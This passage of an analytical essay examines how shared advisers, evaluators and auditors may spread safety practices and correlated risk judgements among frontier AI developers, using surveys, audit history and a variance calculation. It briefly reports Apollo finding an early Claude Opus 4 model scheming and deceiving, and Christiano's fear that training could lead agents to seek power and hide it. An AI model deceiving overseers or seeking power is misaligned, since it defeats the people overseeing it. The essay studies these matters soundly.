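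| UK AI Security Institute | The same two models, jointly with the US institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary access before release; public reports |

Evaluators who get better access can have less freedom to publish. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information for METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Readers can therefore take the condition into account, which they can't do with an adviser's private terms.

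In 2025 Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic included this advice in its published safety report on the finished model, so every other developer could read about the problem without anyone breaking a confidence. If an adviser had given the same warning in private, it would probably have stayed within the company.

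Gray Swan is a less comfortable case because it tested Anthropic's model and its co-founder, Zico Kolter, chairs OpenAI's safety committee. An audit firm would normally have to check such a connection against independence rules before accepting the work. It is unknown what Gray Swan and Anthropic did about this connection.

#### One virology test at three developers

The Virology Capabilities Test, which xAI used on Grok 4, is one test that several rivals use. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology questions in its April 2025 safety report on o3, and Anthropic reported results from them in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.

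Hendrycks may have influenced xAI's choice to use SecureBio's test, but he isn't known to have advised OpenAI or Anthropic. All three developers could use the test because SecureBio, an outside organisation, had written the questions and was willing to supply them. SecureBio had a reason to offer the test widely, and a developer could run it without learning anything about a competitor.

But the companies used the results differently. Anthropic treated the test as one of several pieces of evidence about whether the model needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI used it as part of a larger set of biology tests. xAI dropped the limit it had given as an example. So the test spread much further than any rule about what score should delay a release.

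### Adviser, evaluator and auditor compared

| | Shared adviser | AI evaluator | Financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the company chooses to show | Models and documents, mostly by voluntary agreement | Accounts, executives and board minutes |
| Method | Mainly personal judgement | Mostly written tests | Public standards and the firm's own written rules |
| Publication | None expected | Common, sometimes with the developer's approval | An opinion each year |
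| Independence | Depends on the individual and the contract | Depends largely on the evaluator's own policy | Law and professional rules |
| Liability | Contract and trade-secret law | Contract and trade-secret law | These, plus lawsuits by investors and creditors |

A written method helps a practice spread most. Different employees can apply it at different companies, so it doesn't depend on one person's memory or time. It also separates the practice from confidential information about each developer. An evaluator can run the same deception test at two developers without telling either one how the other did. An adviser who draws on experience has to keep the two separate in conversation, which is harder.

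Publishing an evaluation method also helps, since developers that never hired the evaluator can copy it. But a company may train its model to pass a test if the questions are public, so evaluators often have to keep them private and publish only the procedure and the score.

Separate teams and consent rules protect secrets. Liability probably does too, though not completely, because the Consolidata case gave auditors a reason to hide leaks as well as a reason not to leak. Ascher describes the massive lawsuits that audit firms face when investors and creditors lose money through fraud or error. People harmed by an AI model that an evaluator had wrongly passed would have a much less settled legal claim.

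The main advantage of advisers over evaluators is that they can address questions for which no test exists yet, such as whether a company is testing for the wrong danger, and can keep arguing for changes after the report is finished. An evaluator that helped a developer fix its safety procedures would then be assessing its own work.

### The new demand for audits

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, the White House published the first deadlines, including December 31 for hiring external auditors. The six companies that accepted them are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

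*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31 but has until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. Oddly, the auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they might be expected to check are due. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

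Some companies may ask their new auditors to help write the standards. This would be an unusually good way to spread a practice, because an auditor with two clients could give both the same draft. But it would also weaken the audit, since the auditor would later be judging rules it had helped to write.

The controls are supposed to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post). This wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Francis and colleagues found that auditors' own rules affected accounts even under detailed American accounting standards. An auditor's rules should matter more under vaguer safety standards, though nobody has tested this for AI.

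The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31. A financial audit committee has a similar role but hires the auditor itself, while here the company could have hired its auditor a month before the committee met. Illinois law goes further than the voluntary accord and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

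### If few firms can do the work

If fewer than six auditors are available, at least two of the six companies must share one. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs of companies would share an auditor. The last two columns assume, unrealistically, that each company picks an auditor at random, with every auditor equally likely.

| Qualified auditors | Fewest pairs that must share | Average number if choices are random | Chance that no pair shares |
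|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.75 | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 15% |

In practice companies would try to avoid a close rival's auditor, so the true numbers should be lower than the averages. But avoiding one becomes expensive when there are few auditors to choose from. The UCLA dissertation gives some evidence that auditors charge more to clients who worry about leaks. A developer that couldn't find an auditor free of ties to rivals might pay for a separate team, or might show the auditor less, which would protect its secrets but make the audit worse.

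A shortage would also make auditors harder to discipline. When Andersen collapsed, most of its clients moved to one of the four remaining large accounting firms, according to a 2003 report by GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency. GAO also found that smaller firms faced many barriers to joining the top tier. If an AI auditor that served three of the six companies did poor work, regulators might hesitate to bar it, because the other auditors might not have enough qualified staff to take over.

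New auditing organizations could ease the shortage, but the people most qualified to start them have often worked for a developer. An organization might be formally independent of its clients even though its staff had recently left one of them and expected to work for another. Waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors would help, but they would leave fewer people to do audits in the first years.

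## Do shared advisers make companies see risk alike?

Shared advisers probably make companies' safety tests and vocabulary more alike, but there is no good evidence that they have made companies agree on how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. Safety specialists disagree widely on both questions. Companies that see risk alike often have the same public evidence, staff with the same former employers, or the same commercial pressures, so a shared adviser is only one possible explanation.

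### Tests, estimates and decisions

Outsiders benefit when companies use the same tests. If two developers report scores on the same honesty test, readers can compare their models, and a developer that stops reporting its score will attract questions.

Agreement about the level of danger is harder to interpret. Suppose five companies each put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. They may have reached that figure separately, or they may all have accepted the same adviser's argument. The figures look equally reassuring either way, but a flaw in a shared argument could lead all five companies to underestimate the danger.

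Companies can also make the same decisions without sharing a view of risk. xAI removed the numerical limits from its safety framework in June 2026. *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's accusation that, four months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. No known adviser connected the two companies at the time. Competition is a simpler explanation, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, while everyone shares the benefit.

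### The arithmetic of correlated error

Suppose *n* judges estimate the same risk, and each estimate misses the truth by a random error with variance *s*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the judges' average is

*s*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

This follows from adding the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs* each, then dividing by *n*². Extra judges shrink the second term but not the first. With *r* = 0.5, the average of a thousand judges varies slightly more than the average of two independent ones.

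The table shows the results for five judges when *s* = 1. The last column is the variance an observer would expect among the five estimates, which is *s*(1 − *r*).

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent judges | Visible variance among the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

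As the correlation rises, the judges appear to agree more while their average becomes less reliable. At *r* = 0.5, an observer who wrongly assumed the judges were independent would divide the visible variance by five and estimate the variance of the average as 0.1, when it is actually 0.6.

A shared adviser reduces the independence of the companies' judgments less when it serves only some of them. Suppose three of five companies share an adviser and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the other two companies' errors are independent. The variance of the average error is then 0.32 times that of a single company's error, so averaging the five judgments is about as accurate as averaging three independent ones.

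A good shared adviser also makes each company's estimate more accurate, but the average of their estimates can still get worse. Suppose five companies make uncorrelated estimates, each with a variance of 1, so the average has a variance of 0.2. If the adviser halves each company's variance but raises the correlation between estimates to 0.5, the variance of the average rises to 0.3. At that correlation, the adviser would have to cut each company's variance by more than two thirds to improve the average. Companies could therefore be right to hire the same adviser even if this leaves a regulator who relies on their combined judgement worse informed.

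Shared tests can create the same problem. If five developers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they all rely on a single test with the same 10% chance of missing it, all five will miss it once in ten cases.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI developers. In the formula, *r* is the correlation between judges' errors, not their opinions. Two competent judges will often agree because they are both right, so agreement alone is weak evidence that their errors are correlated.

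### How much do safety specialists agree?

The choice of adviser matters more when specialists disagree, and *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found more disagreement than its author had expected. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they don't show what specialists think now. Seven people accepted, at least partly, the standard story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two rejected it. The other eight didn't necessarily reject it, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics.

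The interviewees also had no common view of the field's mistakes. Some regretted that safety advocates had supported the leading AI companies, while others criticised calls for a pause. Several complained that the field was too insular or lacked independent thought. But the interviewer had asked them not to defer to others' opinions, so they may have disagreed more than they would when advising a company. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, took part.

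The newer *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* found a wide range of estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit for leaders of the field gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

Some of that spread may come from the wording. One respondent wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another asked how much control most people have over their time even today. Two advisers could therefore give a company the same percentage while worrying about different futures.

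The leaders agreed more about priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. A commenter called this an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people partly for their views and recommended memos promoting that concern. The organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos.

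Both may be partly right. Reading the same memos could easily have affected what people thought deserved more attention, but it plainly didn't make their estimates of the overall danger more alike. An adviser might similarly persuade companies to worry about the same subjects, but not to the same degree.

Another commenter described Dan Hendrycks as probably the biggest critic of the field's consensus among academic machine-learning researchers. If that is correct, Hendrycks, the adviser with the most company ties, wasn't simply passing on the standard view to each client, though he might still have made his clients more alike.

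#### Disagreement after discussion

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tested more directly whether experts converge when they read each other's reasons. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and 214 completed all three. After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous explanations, and could change their answers.

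Experts in a study by Saeri and colleagues agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility for most of the 24 risks it covered. For a consensus, Saeri and colleagues required more than 60% of answers to be at the median and at least 90% to be within one point of it on a five-point scale. The experts still differed sharply over the probability of the worst outcomes, such as more than a million deaths. Their main concerns also differed, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, was in the top three for only 26.8% of them.

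This is fairly good evidence that seeing the same arguments doesn't lead people to the same estimates. However, the survey filled in people's earlier answers in later rounds, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. A trusted adviser who can answer a company's objections in person may also be more persuasive than an anonymous comment.

Shared information may not be enough to make companies see risk alike. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), about 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk concerned causal models, meaning beliefs about what leads to what. Another 26% concerned forecasts, and only 19% concerned facts. An adviser who spreads a way of reasoning from facts to danger could therefore do more to align two companies' views of risk than one who only passes on facts.

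#### Who answers the survey

Estimates of AI risk can depend more on who is asked than on what they discuss. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version before the event started. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, which may partly explain the higher mean, but AI had also advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

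A company that chooses its advisers from a worried group will get worried advice, whether or not its rivals use the same people. Two companies that hired different advisers from the February summit could get views as similar as if they had shared an adviser, or as far apart as 5% and 95%.

Two surveys found that people outside the companies are worried too, and few of the respondents can have had a safety adviser in common. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. In September 2026, a majority of the national security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) placed the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would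 tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

### Two advisers, two decisions

In the autumn of 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation while estimating the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Hendrycks did nearly the opposite that autumn, giving up his company roles and calling for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

Christiano gave his reasons for joining in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that progress could then accelerate dramatically. Current training methods reward AI agents for getting high scores, and he feared this could lead them to seek power and hide what they were doing. He described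 the percentages he gave as a rough statement of belief, not the output of a precise model.

Hendrycks's proposed pause would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure, as Constantin reported from the DealBook Summit. Max Hodak, a Neuralink co-founder on the same panel, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

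Constantin's account includes no estimate from Hendrycks of the probability of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether he and Christiano disagree about the danger. Their remedies also overlap. Christiano wants domestic and international coordination, and says developers should slow down "as necessary".

Their choices may have depended more on how much power each had. Christiano was joining a committee that can halt the release of a model, while Hendrycks had no vote at any company he is known to have advised. Someone who expects to influence a company has more reason to stay than someone who doesn't, even if both think the situation is equally bad. So a company that shared Hendrycks's estimate of the risk might still reject his advice, and an outsider who knows that two companies share an adviser couldn't predict from that what either will do.

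Some of Christiano's readers had expected him to speak less freely after joining. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that he was still warning in public that November, when he discussed the speed of AI progress on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. This only partly answers their worry, because a director can more easily warn about the whole industry than criticize OpenAI.

### Other reasons for agreement

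A single event can influence the whole field at once. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, in which he cited the risk of human extinction. Alexander argues that company leaders had been giving such warnings since before they had AI companies. If so, advisers whom those companies later hired can't have caused their leaders' agreement.

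In early November, METR estimated that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). Two weeks later, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described fears of catastrophe as higher than ever and traced them to a report on Anthropic's acceleration. People could learn about the acceleration without a shared adviser.

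Companies that rely on the same evidence can still make the same errors. If METR's estimate was wrong, everyone who relied on it was wrong in the same direction. OpenAI partly checked the estimate by publishing similar but less alarming evidence about its own research.

#### Employers and training

Employees bring similar views when they move. In September 2026, Joe Benton and Josh Engels left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Independent groups benefit from such people's inside knowledge but may also adopt assumptions common at the companies.

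Training programmes could have a similar effect earlier in people's careers. One respondent to the February survey thought most AI safety fellowships worked as internship programmes for the leading AI companies. If so, safety teams at rival developers may have learned the same methods from the same teachers before any adviser arrived. A count of where fellows end up would be better evidence than one person's opinion.

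#### Funders

A funder can influence which questions researchers ask and which organisations survive. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supported the survey of national security professionals and also grades AI companies on safety. Its chair, Max Tegmark, has campaigned against one of those companies. The survey and the grades therefore aren't fully independent evidence, though that doesn't make the survey's results wrong.

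Anthropic may become an important source of money for the field. Its co-founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and its November 2026 share offering valued it at more than $1 trillion. Safety groups that hope for donations from its founders or staff have a reason to be careful about what they say, even if no donor asks them to be.

### Fear of signing

Hendrycks has claimed that this kind of pressure affected a campaign he helped lead. On November 18, his Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which criticizes Anthropic's safety branding. He said some groups privately backed the statement but were afraid to sign it. He did not name them, and no such group is known to have replied publicly.

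The claim is plausible because a safety group may depend on Anthropic for model access or research partnerships, or hope that its members will find jobs there. But the claim also suits Hendrycks, because it implies that his statement has more support than the list of signatories shows, and nobody can check it without names.

Several heads of safety organisations did sign, including Tegmark, Nate Soares of MIRI and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution. A day later, Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted under his forum name, that the company wasn't behaving sensibly even by its leaders' own view of the danger. METR, which needs access to developers' models, had also questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk reports, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So fear hasn't silenced the whole field, but we can learn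 little from these critics about whether others are afraid to speak.

Groups may also have declined to sign because they disagreed with the text. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. Someone with that mixed opinion could easily refuse to sign a text calling the company's conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power".

The signatures are weak evidence about whether people see risk alike. Supporters included safety researchers, critics of present-day AI harms and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Hendrycks said the coalition disagreed "on almost everything". By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), but later signers could see who had already signed, so these aren't 1,000 independent judgements.

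An anonymous survey could test his claim by asking safety groups whether they agreed with the statement, whether they had signed it, and how much they relied on Anthropic for money or access. If fear kept groups from signing, then among those that agreed with the statement, the groups that relied more on Anthropic would be less likely to have signed.

### Separating advisers from shared facts

The best evidence that advisers cause agreement would come from companies' private estimates before and after the advice. Suppose safety teams at companies A and B put the chance of a certain accident at 10% and 40%. After six months with the same adviser, their estimates are 20% and 25%, so the gap has shrunk by 25 percentage points. Over the same period, the gap between two companies without a shared adviser shrinks from 30 points to 20. All four companies read the same public reports, which could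 explain a 10-point drop, and the adviser might account for the other 15 points.

Even with enough companies, such a comparison would show only that the estimates had converged. To find out whether the errors had become correlated, a researcher would need forecasts that can later be checked, such as the date a model will first pass a particular test. If shared advisers cause correlated errors, pairs of companies that share an adviser should err in the same direction more often than other pairs.

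Odd details that two companies share are better evidence of an adviser's influence than general concerns they share, just as identical wrong answers are better evidence that students copied than identical right ones. Two companies may both worry about biological weapons because the danger is real. But if they share an adviser and set the same arbitrary limit on an obscure test, or both overlook a danger that their rivals noticed, the adviser becomes a much more likely explanation. An investigator would still have to check whether both companies took the detail from the same published paper.
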